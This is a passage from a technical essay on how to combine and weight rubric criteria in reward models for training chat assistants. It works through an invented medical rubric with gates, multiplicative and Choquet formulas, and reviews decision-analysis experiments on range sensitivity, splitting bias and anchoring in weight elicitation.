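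*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) adapts the gate to partial credit. A response gets 0 if it scores below half on one essential criterion, or if it only partly meets two of them. Zheng and colleagues put a threshold on the total instead, so a response that earns fewer than 10 of 30 rubric points contributes nothing to the benchmark score. Since this threshold doesn't require any particular criterion, a response can pass it by earning points on minor ones.

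If the emergency call is mandatory, the response that meets only the other three criteria falls from 12/22 to 0, while the response with only the call keeps its 10/22. This gate corrects the ranking even with the original weights. But it gives 0 to every other response that leaves out the call, though the physician does not consider them equally bad. If every response in a GRPO group leaves out the call, all the scores are 0 and the policy learns nothing from them.

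Gates also magnify the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly fails each mandatory criterion 5% of the time, independently. With five such criteria, a perfect response would get 0 about 23% of the time. *Bank-World* reduces this risk by tying all 25 of its required-action criteria to deterministic checks.

Lv and colleagues soften the gate, so a dependent criterion keeps 60% of its credit when the response fails a weak prerequisite and 20% when it fails a strong one. If urging the call were a strong prerequisite for listing questions, a list worth 4 points would earn only 0.8 when the response didn't urge the call. These factors can shrink a contribution but not reverse its sign, so they can't express the two effects of lifestyle advice. Lv and colleagues also say that their method doesn't cover alternatives or mutually exclusive criteria.

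For joint requirements, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* groups criteria and multiplies the verdicts within each group, so a group earns its points only if the response meets all of its criteria. The gain from improving on one criterion therefore depends on how often the policy meets the others in its group. If a group has four criteria and the policy meets each of them half the time, independently, making one of them a percentage point more likely raises the chance of meeting all four by only an eighth of a percentage point. If the policy already meets the other three every time, the same improvement raises that chance by a full percentage point.

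### The multiplicative form

Keeney and Raiffa's textbook gives a formula in which all the criteria can reinforce or partly replace one another. Let *u*ᵢ be how fully a response meets criterion *i*, from 0 to 1. Let *k*ᵢ, the scaling constant, be the utility of a response that meets only that criterion, on a scale where a perfect response has utility 1. The overall utility *u* satisfies

$$1+Ku=\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1+Kk_iu_i)\qquad\text{where}\qquad 1+K=\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1+Kk_i)$$

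The second equation makes a perfect response score 1, and it determines *K* once the scaling constants are known. If the constants sum to 1, *K* is 0 and the utility is an ordinary weighted sum. If they sum to less than 1, *K* is positive, and meeting all the criteria together is worth more than the total value of meeting each one alone. If they sum to more than 1, *K* lies between −1 and 0, and the criteria partly substitute for one another.

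According to Keeney's *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (1975), one of these two forms must hold if there are at least three criteria and at least one of them meets two conditions. First, the evaluator's trade-offs between that criterion and any other must not depend on the rest. Second, the criterion must be utility independent, meaning that preferences between gambles on it alone don't depend on the fixed levels of the others. An analyst can find each constant by asking what chance of a perfect response, with a useless one otherwise, would be as good as being sure of a response that meets only that criterion. *A Method for Integrating Utility Analysis into an Expert System* (2013) describes software that asks users lottery questions like this.

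The formula's weakness is that one *K* sets the direction of every interaction. The physician values the emergency call at 100, an explanation of causes at 6 and the two together at 102. For these two criteria alone, the constants are 100/102 and 6/102, which sum to more than 1 and give *K* = −0.68. The physician values a list of questions at 1 and the call with the list at 103, so the constants for that pair are 100/103 and 1/103, which give *K* = 2.06. A formula for the whole rubric can't represent both interactions, because its single *K* can't be both negative and positive.

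Choosing one sign anyway can undo a repair. In the repaired rubric, the four weights are 0.52, 0.20, 0.16 and 0.12 of the total. Suppose its writer wants the other criteria to count for more when the call is also present, and so halves the four constants to 0.26, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.06, which makes *K* about 4.6. The response with only the call then scores 0.26, while the response that meets only the other three criteria scores 0.34. The response without the call wins again because the lesser criteria now reinforce one another too.

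### Pairwise interactions and the Choquet integral

A more flexible formula gives each pair of criteria its own term. Write A, B, C and D for the verdicts on the call, causes, questions and lifestyle advice. The physician's values are exactly

$$v=100A+6B+C-4D-4AB+2AC+5AD$$

The call and the explanation are partial substitutes, so their joint term is negative. Lifestyle advice subtracts 4 by itself, but its joint term with the call adds 5, so the two terms add up to +1.

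This is a case of the multilinear form, which can have a term for every set of criteria. *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models* (2013) presents it alongside the additive and multiplicative forms. If the criteria are yes-or-no and the terms are unrestricted, the multilinear form can represent any value function. But *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models* (2013) explains that if the evaluator's preferences satisfy utility independence, the total effect of improving a criterion can never be negative. The physician's view of lifestyle advice breaks that rule, so a multilinear formula can represent the view, but utility independence can't justify the formula.

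The Choquet integral, a standard tool in decision analysis, builds in a similar rule. In its general form, as *The Choquet integral for the aggregation of interval scales* (2008) describes, the evaluator assigns an importance to every set of criteria as well as to each criterion. A version due to Michel Grabisch keeps only the interactions between pairs. Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026), in *CHOQOLATE*, write it as

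$$C(u)=\sum_j a_ju_j+\sum_{j<l}b_{jl}\min(u_j,u_l)+\sum_{j<l}c_{jl}\max(u_j,u_l)$$

The coefficients are nonnegative and sum to 1. The minimum suits joint requirements because it is high only if the response does well on both criteria, while the maximum suits substitutes because it is high if the response does well on either. Kazmierczak and colleagues learn the coefficients from data to classify images, where detecting a cat's hair, muzzle and tail provides largely the same evidence.

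With partial credit, taking the minimum lowers the score less than multiplying does. If a response half meets each of two joint criteria, the minimum is 0.5 and the product is 0.25. Taking the minimum also means comparing levels on different criteria, so half meeting one has to be as satisfactory as half meeting the other.

For the chest-tightness rubric, the closest Choquet version is

$$v=96A+2B+C+4\max(A,B)+2\min(A,C)+\min(A,D)$$

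The coefficients sum to 106, the physician's value for a response that meets all four criteria. Dividing by 106 puts the score on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula matches the physician on 12 of the 16 possible sets of criteria. It differs on the four sets with lifestyle advice and no call, where the physician subtracts 4 points. The formula subtracts nothing there because a Choquet integral never falls when a response meets another criterion.

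The next table compares the formulas on several responses. The sum and the gate use weights of 100, 2, 3 and 1, which are right for responses that urge the call.

| Criteria met | Physician | Sum | Gate | Choquet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Call, lifestyle | 101 | 101 | 101 | 101 |
| Causes | 6 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Lifestyle | −4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Causes, questions | 7 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
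| Causes, questions, lifestyle | 3 | 6 | 0 | 7 |

All the errors are in responses that omit the call. Among those responses, the sum gives a higher reward when the policy adds harmful lifestyle advice, while the gate and the Choquet integral give the same reward with or without it.

### The number of judgments required

More flexible formulas require more numbers from the evaluator.

| Formula | Numbers for *n* criteria | 4 criteria | 11 criteria | 30 criteria |
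|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | *n* | 4 | 11 | 30 |
| Multiplicative | *n* | 4 | 11 | 30 |
| All pairwise interactions | *n*(*n* + 1)/2 | 10 | 66 | 465 |
| Every set of criteria | 2ⁿ − 1 | 15 | 2,047 | about 1.07 billion |

One of the two numbers for each pair in the Choquet formula above is redundant, because the minimum and maximum of two levels always add up to the sum of the levels.

*Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) says sums are popular because people can assess them easily. The fullest form is workable for very short lists of criteria. Keeney describes a study by Yntema and Klem, who asked 20 US Air Force pilots how safe it was to land with different cloud ceilings, visibility and remaining fuel. Their formula had eight scaling constants for these three attributes. They had each pilot choose one situation from each of 40 pairs, compared the choices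 with the formula's predictions and judged the results satisfactory. For four or more attributes, Keeney considered only the additive and multiplicative forms practical.

But nobody has to specify an interaction for every pair of criteria. The graphs that Lv and colleagues built for HealthBench have about 11 criteria and 11 dependencies per rubric, so a weight for each criterion and a strength for each dependency come to about 22 numbers, instead of the 66 needed to cover every pair. Keeney also suggested using different functions for different ranges of attribute values. With separate weights for responses that urge the call and responses that don't, the chest-tightness rubric needs only seven numbers, one for the call and two for each of the other criteria. These seven numbers capture every interaction, including the harm from lifestyle advice, because every interaction involves the call.

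### Choosing different criteria

Decision analysts often see an interaction as a sign of badly chosen criteria. Keeney (1981), in *Analysis of Preference Dependencies among Objectives*, recommends finding out why the preferences depend on one another, then dividing the attributes into components or replacing them with a set that interacts less. Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards also favored restructuring in their 1986 textbook *Decision Analysis and Behavioral Research*. Keeney later distinguished fundamental objectives, which people want for their own sake, from means objectives, which matter because they help achieve something else. Two means to the same end will often interact, since one is worth less once the other has achieved that end.

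The chest-tightness criteria are mostly means. The physician wants the user to reach hospital in time, understand his symptoms, be ready to talk to a doctor and stay healthy in the long run. Criteria for those outcomes could have these scores:

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Reaches hospital in time | 100 if the response urges the call; otherwise +4 for explaining causes and −5 for lifestyle advice |
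| Understands his symptoms | 2 for explaining causes |
| Is ready to talk to a doctor | For listing questions, 3 with the call and 1 without |
| Stays healthy in the long run | 1 for lifestyle advice |

The four scores add up to the physician's value for all 16 sets. But the interactions are now in the criteria instead of the formula, so the judge has to consider several parts of the response together to score the first outcome, and has to notice the call again to score the third.

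Merging criteria is harmless when the merged criterion is easy to judge and loses nothing of value. "Gives the right drug at the right dose" can replace two criteria, because neither part is useful alone. "Sends the user to hospital by a suitable route" can replace a list of alternatives. For long lists, *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) has the judge rate coverage from superficial to near-ideal, without counting repetitive or generic items as stronger coverage. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) tells rubric writers to remove criteria that add almost nothing to the others. It also favors criteria about how the parts of a response work together, which deliberately puts some interactions inside a single criterion.

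Merging criteria works less well when the parts have value separately. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merges the 32 criteria of the car-accident rubric into four. A response fails one of these, emergency recognition, if it doesn't recommend urgent evaluation or doesn't tell the user to avoid eating and drinking. A response that sends the user to hospital but omits the second instruction therefore loses the same 59 points as one that tells the user to stay at home. Partial credit could separate the two, but the judge would then have to decide how much each instruction matters, which the original weights were supposed to make explicit.

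Grouping can also go too far. To keep every interaction in the chest-tightness rubric within a group, its writer would have to group the call with all three other criteria. That would leave only one criterion, and scoring it would amount to holistic scoring with the rubric in view.

Lv and colleagues tested a smaller change by writing each dependency into the text of the dependent criterion and keeping the sum. The average score across three benchmarks and two models was 66.5 after training on the original criteria, 70.2 with the rewritten criteria, and 73.3 with separate verdicts combined through the dependency graph. Rewriting the criteria therefore achieved about half of the graph's gain, although both methods relied on the same annotations.

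Merged criteria need new weights too. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* adds up the old weights, which gives 118 points to discussing possible causes and 59 to recognizing an emergency. A response that fails to recognize an emergency but meets the other three criteria still scores 174/233, or about 0.75. Adding up the old weights doesn't show whether discussing causes is really worth twice as much as recognizing an emergency, which is a question for a physician.

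## Experiments on whether people adjust weights to the range of outcomes

A physician can't say whether discussing causes is worth twice as much as recognizing an emergency without knowing what counts as failing or meeting each criterion. In an additive value function, a criterion's weight measures the value of moving from its worst level to its best. If either level changes, the weight has to change too. Since the 1970s, psychologists and decision analysts have tested whether people make this adjustment. In most of their experiments, people adjusted too little or not at all.

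### Why a weight needs a range

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, illustrate the rule with apartments. Suppose a tenant values a rent cut from $300 to $280 exactly as much as living 5 miles from work instead of 15. An analyst scores the apartments on each criterion, from 0 for the worst one available to 100 for the best. The rent cut raises the rent score by 10 points, and the shorter trip raises the distance score by 50. The two improvements must add the same amount to the total, so rent needs five times the weight of distance.

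If the available apartments are instead all between 5 and 15 miles from work, the shorter trip covers the whole distance scale and is worth 100 points, so rent needs ten times the weight of distance. The tenant's preferences have not changed, but the distance scale covers half as much value, so its weight relative to rent halves. If the analyst makes the weights sum to 1, the weight of distance falls from 1/6 to 1/11.

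When value rises in a straight line with the level of each criterion, the correct new weight is

$$w_i^*=\frac{w_i\,r_i/R_i}{\sum_j w_j\,r_j/R_j}$$

Here *w* is the old weight, *R* is the old range and *r* is the new range. Halving a range halves the numerator, and the denominator makes the weights sum to 1 again.

The range sensitivity index measures how much of this correction a person makes. If *w*′ is the weight the person states after the change, the index for a criterion is

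$$\text{RSI}=\frac{\dfrac{w'}{1-w'}-\dfrac{w}{1-w}}{\dfrac{w^*}{1-w^*}-\dfrac{w}{1-w}}$$

Each fraction of the form *w*/(1 − *w*) compares the criterion's weight with the combined weight of all the others. The index divides the change the person made by the change the theory requires, so 1 means a correct adjustment and 0 means none. A negative index means the person moved the weight in the wrong direction.

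### How much people adjust

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt gave 24 psychology students two problems, choosing an apartment and choosing a site for a liquefied natural gas plant. Each had five options and six criteria. The students scored the options and weighted the criteria, then repeated the exercise with a different range on one criterion. For the apartments, break-ins per year ran from 0 to 20 in one version and from 0 to 15 in the other. The students had instructions to take ranges into account, with an example of how to do it.

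Four students couldn't follow the instructions. The other 20 produced 40 revised weights, of which 19 moved in the right direction, 16 in the wrong direction and 5 stayed the same. One student had given break-ins a weight of 0.229 and should have raised it to 0.402 for the wider range, but chose 0.235. About half of the required changes were 0.05 or smaller, so ordinary inconsistency between a student's first and second answers could have hidden some real adjustment. Using the students' weights instead of the correct ones changed the best option in only 3 of the 40 cases.

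In a second, deliberately simple experiment, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt told 69 students about three cars that differed only in weight and in gas mileage, which ran from 10 to 30 miles per gallon. They said mileage was twice as important as car weight, then doubled every car's mileage, so the range became 20 to 60. By the formula, mileage should then count four times as much as car weight. Of the 34 students asked whether the importance weights should change, 24 said no and 5 gave exactly the right answer. The other 35 received instructions that called for a change, but only 7 moved the importance weights in the right direction, while 14 moved them in the wrong one.

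Those 14 students may have had a good reason. The formula assumes that every extra mile per gallon is worth the same, but that isn't true for a driver who cares about fuel costs. Over 100 miles, going from 10 to 30 miles per gallon saves 6.7 gallons, while going from 20 to 60 saves only 3.3. That driver should therefore give mileage less weight. This doesn't explain why 24 students wanted no change.

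Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suspected that the word "importance" made people less likely to adjust weights to the range of outcomes. People can rank criteria by importance without seeing any options, and they say things like "money is always the most important consideration". So they may treat importance as a fixed property of a criterion and resist changing it when the options change.

*The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) later varied the ranges and compared two ways of obtaining weights. People adjusted their weights too little with both methods, and asking them directly for the ratio between two weights gave worse results than estimating the weights by regression. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) gives the 1993 study's index values as 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean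 of 0.34.

Fischer (1995) tested three methods in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*. One version involved a choice between job offers with starting salaries from $25,000 to $35,000 and either 5 to 25 or 10 to 20 days of vacation.

- Direct importance weighting: participants assign a weight to each criterion.
- Swing weighting: participants compare whole ranges, for instance by judging that going from 5 to 25 vacation days is worth a fifth as much as going from $25,000 to $35,000.
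- Trade-off weighting: participants shrink the range of the more important criterion until the two ranges are equally valuable, for instance by lowering the top salary to $27,000. The analyst works out the weights from the match.

According to Monat, the index was 0.12 for direct weights, 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-off weights. As an example of the adjustment the index measures, if vacation has a fifth of the weight of salary when it ranges from 5 to 25 days, it should have a tenth when the range shrinks to 10 to 20 days.

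| Index | Weight of vacation divided by weight of salary |
|---|---|
| 0 (no adjustment) | 0.200 |
| 0.12 (direct) | 0.188 |
| 0.34 (von Nitzsch and Weber's mean) | 0.166 |
| 0.62 (swing) | 0.138 |
| 0.78 (best trade-off result) | 0.122 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.100 |

Fischer's explanation is that people adjust weights more when the question makes them compare differences in value across criteria. Lin (2013), in *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, found the same pattern. Swing and trade-off weights were more sensitive to range than both direct ratios and weights from the analytic hierarchy process, which builds weights from comparisons of pairs of criteria. But trade-off questions have their own bias. In Fischer's experiments, they produced a higher weight for the most important criterion than either of the other methods did.

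In a more encouraging result, Goldstein reported in 1990 that graduate students changed their weights when the range of apartment rents changed. Monat describes this sensitivity as relatively high, but Goldstein didn't calculate an index, so the students may still have adjusted too little.

### When the value of a difference changes

Monat also counts a 1991 study by Jane Beattie and Jonathan Baron as evidence that people fail to adjust, because range had no effect in five of its six experiments. But *Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000) describes a different task, in which participants rated whole options that varied on two criteria, such as a purchase with a given price and travel time. The experimenters inferred from the ratings how much of one criterion made up for a change in the other.

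This exchange rate should not depend on the range. If 50 minutes of travel are worth $20, that should hold whether the prices in the experiment run from $20 to $40 or from $2 to $400. When the exchange rate is constant, the weights on scales from 0 to 100 change with the range exactly as they should, so Beattie and Baron's five results show people being consistent. The exception involved made-up scores for leadership and interpersonal skills, which mean little to anyone who doesn't know how other people score.

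In other experiments, the exchange rate did shift with the range. *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* describes one in which people rated apartments by rent and commute. The difference between a 10-minute and a 26-minute commute mattered less to people who had seen commutes of 1 to 50 minutes than to people who had seen only commutes of 10 to 26 minutes. In *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, Somerville (2022) widened the range of prices by adding an option that should have been irrelevant, and the average participant became willing to pay about 17% more.

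Such effects seem to be strongest when people have no other standard for judging a criterion. In *Attribute Evaluability and the Range Effect*, Yeung and Soman (2005) asked 120 students to choose between two handheld computers, shown alongside others so that prices and quality spanned either a narrow or a wide range. When price was easy to judge and quality was hard, the wider ranges moved the average preference towards the cheaper computer, from 6.3 to 4.5 on a nine-point scale. When price and quality were equally easy to judge, the ranges made no difference.

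These results make the index harder to interpret. If a wider range makes each dollar seem less important, the value of the whole range increases less than the formula assumes. A person who barely changes the weight may then be accurately reporting how important the range seems. But that impression is a poor guide to how a chat assistant's response affects its user. A wrong dose does the same harm whatever other responses the physician has read. Baron argues more generally that value depends on what happens, not on which options someone considered, except when the other options affect the outcome, such as by causing disappointment at missing first prize.

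People also neglect amounts when they price a single benefit. Baron cites a study by Jones-Lee, Loomes and Philips in which people would pay only 20% more for a car safety device that prevented three times as much risk. Suppose one device prevents 4 units of risk and is worth $100 to them, and another prevents 12 units and is worth $120. Each unit of risk reduction is then worth $25 in the first case and $10 in the second, so an analyst has no single exchange rate between money and safety to use.

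### Monat's three cars

Monat shows how too little adjustment can change a decision, using the example of a buyer choosing between three cars. Each cell of the table gives the car's actual level, followed by its score from 0 (the worst of the three) to 10 (the best).

| Criterion | Importance weight | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.7 | $16,100 (0) | $16,000 (5) | $15,900 (10) |
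| Miles per gallon | 0.1 | 26 (10) | 23 (2.5) | 22 (0) |
| Performance | 0.1 | 8 (10) | 5 (0) | 5 (0) |
| Style | 0.1 | 7 (10) | 5 (3.3) | 4 (0) |

Monat calls these local scales because their endpoints come from the options being compared. On such a scale, a price difference of $200 is worth the full 10 points. With a weight of 0.7, that small saving outweighs all of the Accord's advantages.

To correct the weights, Monat supposes that the buyer had a price range of $8,000 in mind when calling price so important. The cars' prices span only $200, so the original price weight of 0.7 is multiplied by 200/8,000, which gives 0.0175 before renormalising. Performance spans 3 points of a 10-point range, so its weight of 0.1 is multiplied by 3/10, which gives 0.03. After renormalising, price has a weight of 0.179, the lowest of the four. Monat also tries weights that give price an index of 0.62.

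| Weights | Weight of price | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.700 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| Index of 0.62 | 0.507 | 4.94 | 3.47 | 5.07 |
| Fully corrected | 0.179 | 8.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

(Monat prints the Accord's uncorrected score as 0.3, but the scores and weights give 3.0.) The Cavalier still wins narrowly at an index of 0.62, the level Fischer found for swing weights.

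The Accord scores 10 on everything except price, where it scores 0, and the Cavalier's scores are the reverse. The Accord therefore wins when the weight of price falls below 0.5, which corresponds to an index of about 0.63. This threshold would be different for other sets of cars. Monat deliberately gave the heaviest weight to the criterion on which the cars were almost equal, so the example shows that a serious error is possible, but not how often one occurs.

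### Two remedies

Swing weighting keeps the local range and has people account for it when they set weights. *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance* describes the usual procedure in health research. Respondents see the worst and best levels of every criterion and rank the improvements between those levels. They then either divide a fixed number of points among the improvements or give the top-ranked one 100 points and rate the others against it. In *A framework for the recursive risk-ranking of foodborne zoonotic threats*, experts used swing weights to compare four kinds of harm from diseases that spread from animals through food, with explicit minimum and maximum levels for each kind of harm.

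The case for this method is that it asks about the quantity a weight is supposed to measure. Fischer's and Lin's results also suggest that people respond to the range when the question mentions it this clearly. Keeney calls neglecting the range "the most common critical mistake" in setting weights. The answers can still be hard to interpret. In *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting*, 459 people weighted seven features of glucose monitors for diabetes, and the average weights ran only from 0.12 to 0.17, close to the 0.14 that equal weighting would give. Respondents may have spread their points evenly to avoid hard choices. But the standard deviations were nearly as large as the averages, so strong individual preferences may instead have canceled out in the averages.

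Monat prefers to keep the importance weights and change the scales. On a global scale, the endpoints are levels that the buyer considers terrible and excellent, whether or not any available car reaches them. If $20,000 scores 0 and $12,000 scores 10, the three cars score 4.875, 5 and 5.125 for price, so the $200 difference is worth only 0.25 points. With global scales for all four criteria and the original weights, the Accord scores about 5.5, the Saturn 5.0 and the Cavalier 4.9.

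If people answered every question perfectly, both remedies would rank the cars the same way, because dividing a score by a wider range has the same effect as shrinking its weight. The disagreement is over which question people answer better. Monat argues that people naturally think in global terms. When 42 people rated the food at two restaurants from 0 to 10, 88% said they had compared the food with that of other restaurants they knew.

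Monat then had 42 graduate students and staff members weight the cars both ways, with prices about $7,000 higher. With global scales and importance weights, everyone's scores put the Accord first and the Saturn above the Cavalier. With swing weights, one person's scores did not put the Accord first, and six people's put the Cavalier above the Saturn. In a second experiment, on three televisions, swing weights put the expected one first for everyone but did not rank the other two in the expected order for 23% of participants. In a third, on electric guitars, swing weights did almost as well as global scales. In the car experiment, the median swing weight of price was 0.33 among participants for whom the methods disagreed and 0.11 among the rest, which suggests that the first group hadn't reduced the weight enough for a $200 range.

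The evidence for global scales is weaker than it appears from these numbers. Monat counted a ranking as wrong if it put a slightly cheaper product above one that was better in every other way. But someone might reasonably prefer the Cavalier to the Saturn, because the Cavalier cost $100 less, got only one mile per gallon less and scored one point worse for style. Monat also chose products with nearly equal prices, which is when local scales are most likely to fail.

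Global scales work only if their endpoints match the range people have in mind when they state importance. Monat suggests that people have such a range in mind unconsciously, but leaves the question to future research. Von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an "intuitive range" were no better than weights based on other ranges. Monat replies that von Nitzsch and Weber never asked people for the endpoints of their intuitive range.

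An analyst can avoid relying on this assumption by fixing global endpoints and then using swing weights between them. In an additive function, a weight must equal the value of moving from one end of its scale to the other, so swing weights are correct for global scales too, although Monat suspects that this method corrects for range twice. Baron describes another check, in which the analyst points out inconsistent answers and asks the respondent to resolve them. In studies of how people value states of health, participants raised no serious objections to this, and different methods agreed better afterwards.

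### What it means to fail a rubric criterion

A yes-or-no criterion also has a range, from a response that fails it to one that meets it. A label such as "Essential", or a score of 9 out of 10 for clinical importance, indicates how important a topic is but does not define either end of that range.

Take another invented case. A parent asks how much fever medicine to give a child, and one criterion is "States the dose", which the judge marks as met only if the dose is correct. A response can fail by leaving the dose out, in which case the parent will probably read the package. It can also fail by giving ten times the correct dose. Suppose a physician values the possible responses like this:

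| Response | Value |
|---|---|
| Correct dose | 4 |
| No dose | 0 |
| Tenfold overdose | −36 |

The dose criterion should have a weight of 4 if failing means leaving the dose out, and 40 if failing means recommending an overdose. If another criterion, explaining when to see a doctor, has a weight of 8, then the dose criterion deserves either half as much weight as that one or five times as much, although the dose is an equally important topic in both cases.

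In practice, some responses fail one way and some the other. The average gain from meeting the criterion is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 40, or 7.6, if a tenth of the failures are overdoses, and 22 if half are. A weight that suits the responses a physician read before training may therefore be wrong for the responses the policy produces later.

No single weight can solve this problem, because the judge gives 0 both for leaving the dose out and for getting it wrong. Suppose the criterion is worth 8 points and the policy's guesses are right one time in ten. Guessing then earns 0.8 points more on average than leaving the dose out, but by the physician's values it makes the average response 32 points worse. The rubric's writer can fix this with two criteria, one worth 4 points for stating the correct dose and one worth −36 for stating a dangerous one. Both weights then measure the change from a response with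 no dose.

The claim that rubric writers neglect ranges is an inference from experiments on other tasks. Many participants in those experiments were students comparing apartments, jobs or cars. A physician who gives a criterion 10 points, by contrast, may have a specific failure in mind. But the rubric doesn't record that failure, so nobody can check whether the weight still fits when responses start to fail in another way.

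Swing weighting would make the writer specify what a failing response says. For the chest-tightness rubric, an analyst could describe a response that fails all four criteria, including exactly what it tells the user instead. The physician would choose which failure to correct first, then compare the value of correcting each of the others with the value of that first correction.

But these answers depend on the starting point, because the criteria interact. The analyst could also describe a response that meets all four criteria and ask how much worse it would be without each one. Asking both sets of questions takes twice as long, but differences between the answers would reveal the interactions. Defining failure precisely for each criterion would not reveal them by itself.

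## Experiments on other errors in setting weights

A rubric's writer can define exactly what failing each criterion means and still give topics total weights that nobody chose. Suppose a medical rubric has one safety criterion worth 10 points and eight completeness criteria, such as mentioning side effects and how to store the drug, worth 3 points each. These weights reflect the writer's view that safety is the most important criterion and each detail is minor. But the completeness criteria total 24 points, and any four of them outweigh safety. A dangerous response with all eight details scores 24/34, or 0.71, while a safe response with none of them scores 0.29.

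The total of 24 could be right, since eight details are worth 24 points if each improves any response by three tenths as much as safety does. But the weights are wrong if the writer chose each 3 to mean "minor" without considering how many criteria there would be. A writer who covered the same details in four criteria might also have given each criterion 3 points, making completeness worth 12.

Long lists of criteria have the same effect in real decisions. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, collected the weights from 61 environmental and energy decisions. In three decisions with 17 to 27 criteria, the five to eight lightest criteria together weighed as much as the heaviest one. Marttunen and colleagues couldn't tell whether the participants intended the weights to add up this way.

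Double counting is a different fault, in which two criteria check the same fact. If one criterion is "States that the drug can cause bleeding" and another is "Warns about the risk of bleeding", a single sentence earns both weights. Deleting either criterion fixes the problem and loses nothing. Deleting the criterion for one of the eight details would stop the rubric from rewarding something the writer wants, so those criteria need smaller weights instead. If completeness as a whole should be worth half as much as safety, each detail should get 5/8 of a point. A scale from 1 to 10, like the one in PRBench, doesn't allow this, because the details total 8 points even at the minimum of 1 point each.

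### Splitting an objective into parts

Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight three objectives described by a total of three, four, five or six criteria. People gave more weight to objectives described in more detail, an effect called the splitting bias. It appeared with several weighting techniques, though it was somewhat weaker when the experimenters inferred weights from judgments of whole options. Weber and colleagues suggest that an objective comes to mind more easily when its parts are spelled out.

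Warning people about the bias doesn't reliably prevent it. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, instructed and trained local residents and university students, who then set weights for a real decision about regulating a system of lakes and rivers. Most of the students avoided the bias. Among nearly all the residents, a topic's total weight grew in proportion to the number of parts it was divided into, as the weight of completeness does when every detail gets 3 points. Some students treated the task as a calculation exercise, according to Marttunen and colleagues, so their success may not carry over to people who are thinking about the decision itself.

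Splitting an objective into parts can raise its average weight considerably. In an example from Pöyhönen (1998), *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, one of two objectives had about half of the weight on average. After the experimenters split it into four parts and the other objective into two, its average weight was 0.64, close to the 0.67 it would have had if all six parts had received equal weights. But one participant in the same group barely changed the objective's weight, from 0.77 to 0.79, and for some people, splitting an objective lowered its weight. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, therefore warn against using group averages to describe individuals.

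Pöyhönen's explanation is that people choose numbers mainly to rank the criteria. Suppose someone gives safety 100 points and completeness 50, so completeness has a third of the weight. If the same person then scores four parts of completeness separately, they may give them 50, 40, 30 and 20 points. Safety still ranks first, but completeness now has 140 of the 240 points, or 58%.

### Spreading weights too evenly

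Another explanation is that people start from equal weights and adjust them too little. In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, Jacobi and Hobbs (2007) built a model on this idea and used it to correct weights that employees of an electric utility had set. Each employee weighted the criteria twice, once all together and once in groups.

Two sets of answers can reveal the error. In a simplified version, a physician wants safety to have 70% of the weight but moves only halfway from equal weights to that figure.

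| Criteria shown | Equal share | Stated weight of safety | Stated weight of completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and completeness | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Safety and eight details | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

The physician gives safety more weight than completeness in the first version and less in the second. When the equal share falls by 0.39, the stated weight of safety falls by half as much. An analyst can therefore infer that the physician moves halfway from the intended weight to the equal share, and can recover the intended weight of 0.70. This method works only if the physician moves the same fraction of the way in both versions.

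The evidence that people spread weights too evenly is mixed. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Jafar Rezaei on a task with known correct weights. Participants gave too much weight to the less important criteria and too little to the more important ones, both with swing weighting and with SMART, which rates every criterion against the least important one. *Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (2015) includes equal weighting among the biases that can seriously distort an analysis and are hard to correct.

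Marttunen and colleagues, however, found no sign of a bias toward equal weights in 96 sets of weights from real decisions. The lightest main objective had an average weight of 0.15 and the heaviest 0.43, and only 5% of the sets were close to equal. This shows that people don't simply give everything the same weight, but they may still adjust too little from equal weights. Someone who states 0.15 and 0.43, for example, may have preferences that call for 0.05 and 0.70.

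### Anchoring in trade-off questions

Trade-off questions made people more sensitive to ranges in Fischer's and Lin's experiments, but the answers depend on which criterion the person has to adjust. Sun and colleagues tested this with 336 people from six European countries, who compared apartments by monthly rent (€600 to €1,500), distance to work (5 to 15 km) and distance to a shopping center (100 to 500 m). Rent was the most important criterion for 85% of them.

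In one question, the rent started at its worst level, €1,500, and participants lowered it until they judged the saving to be as good as cutting the distance to work from 15 km to 5 km. A participant who anchored on €1,500 would stop too close to it, which would equate a small saving with the whole improvement in distance and give rent too much weight.

In another question, participants started with the apartment 15 km from work and shortened that distance until the improvement was as good as having the shops 100 m away instead of 500 m. Stopping too soon here gives distance to work too much weight.

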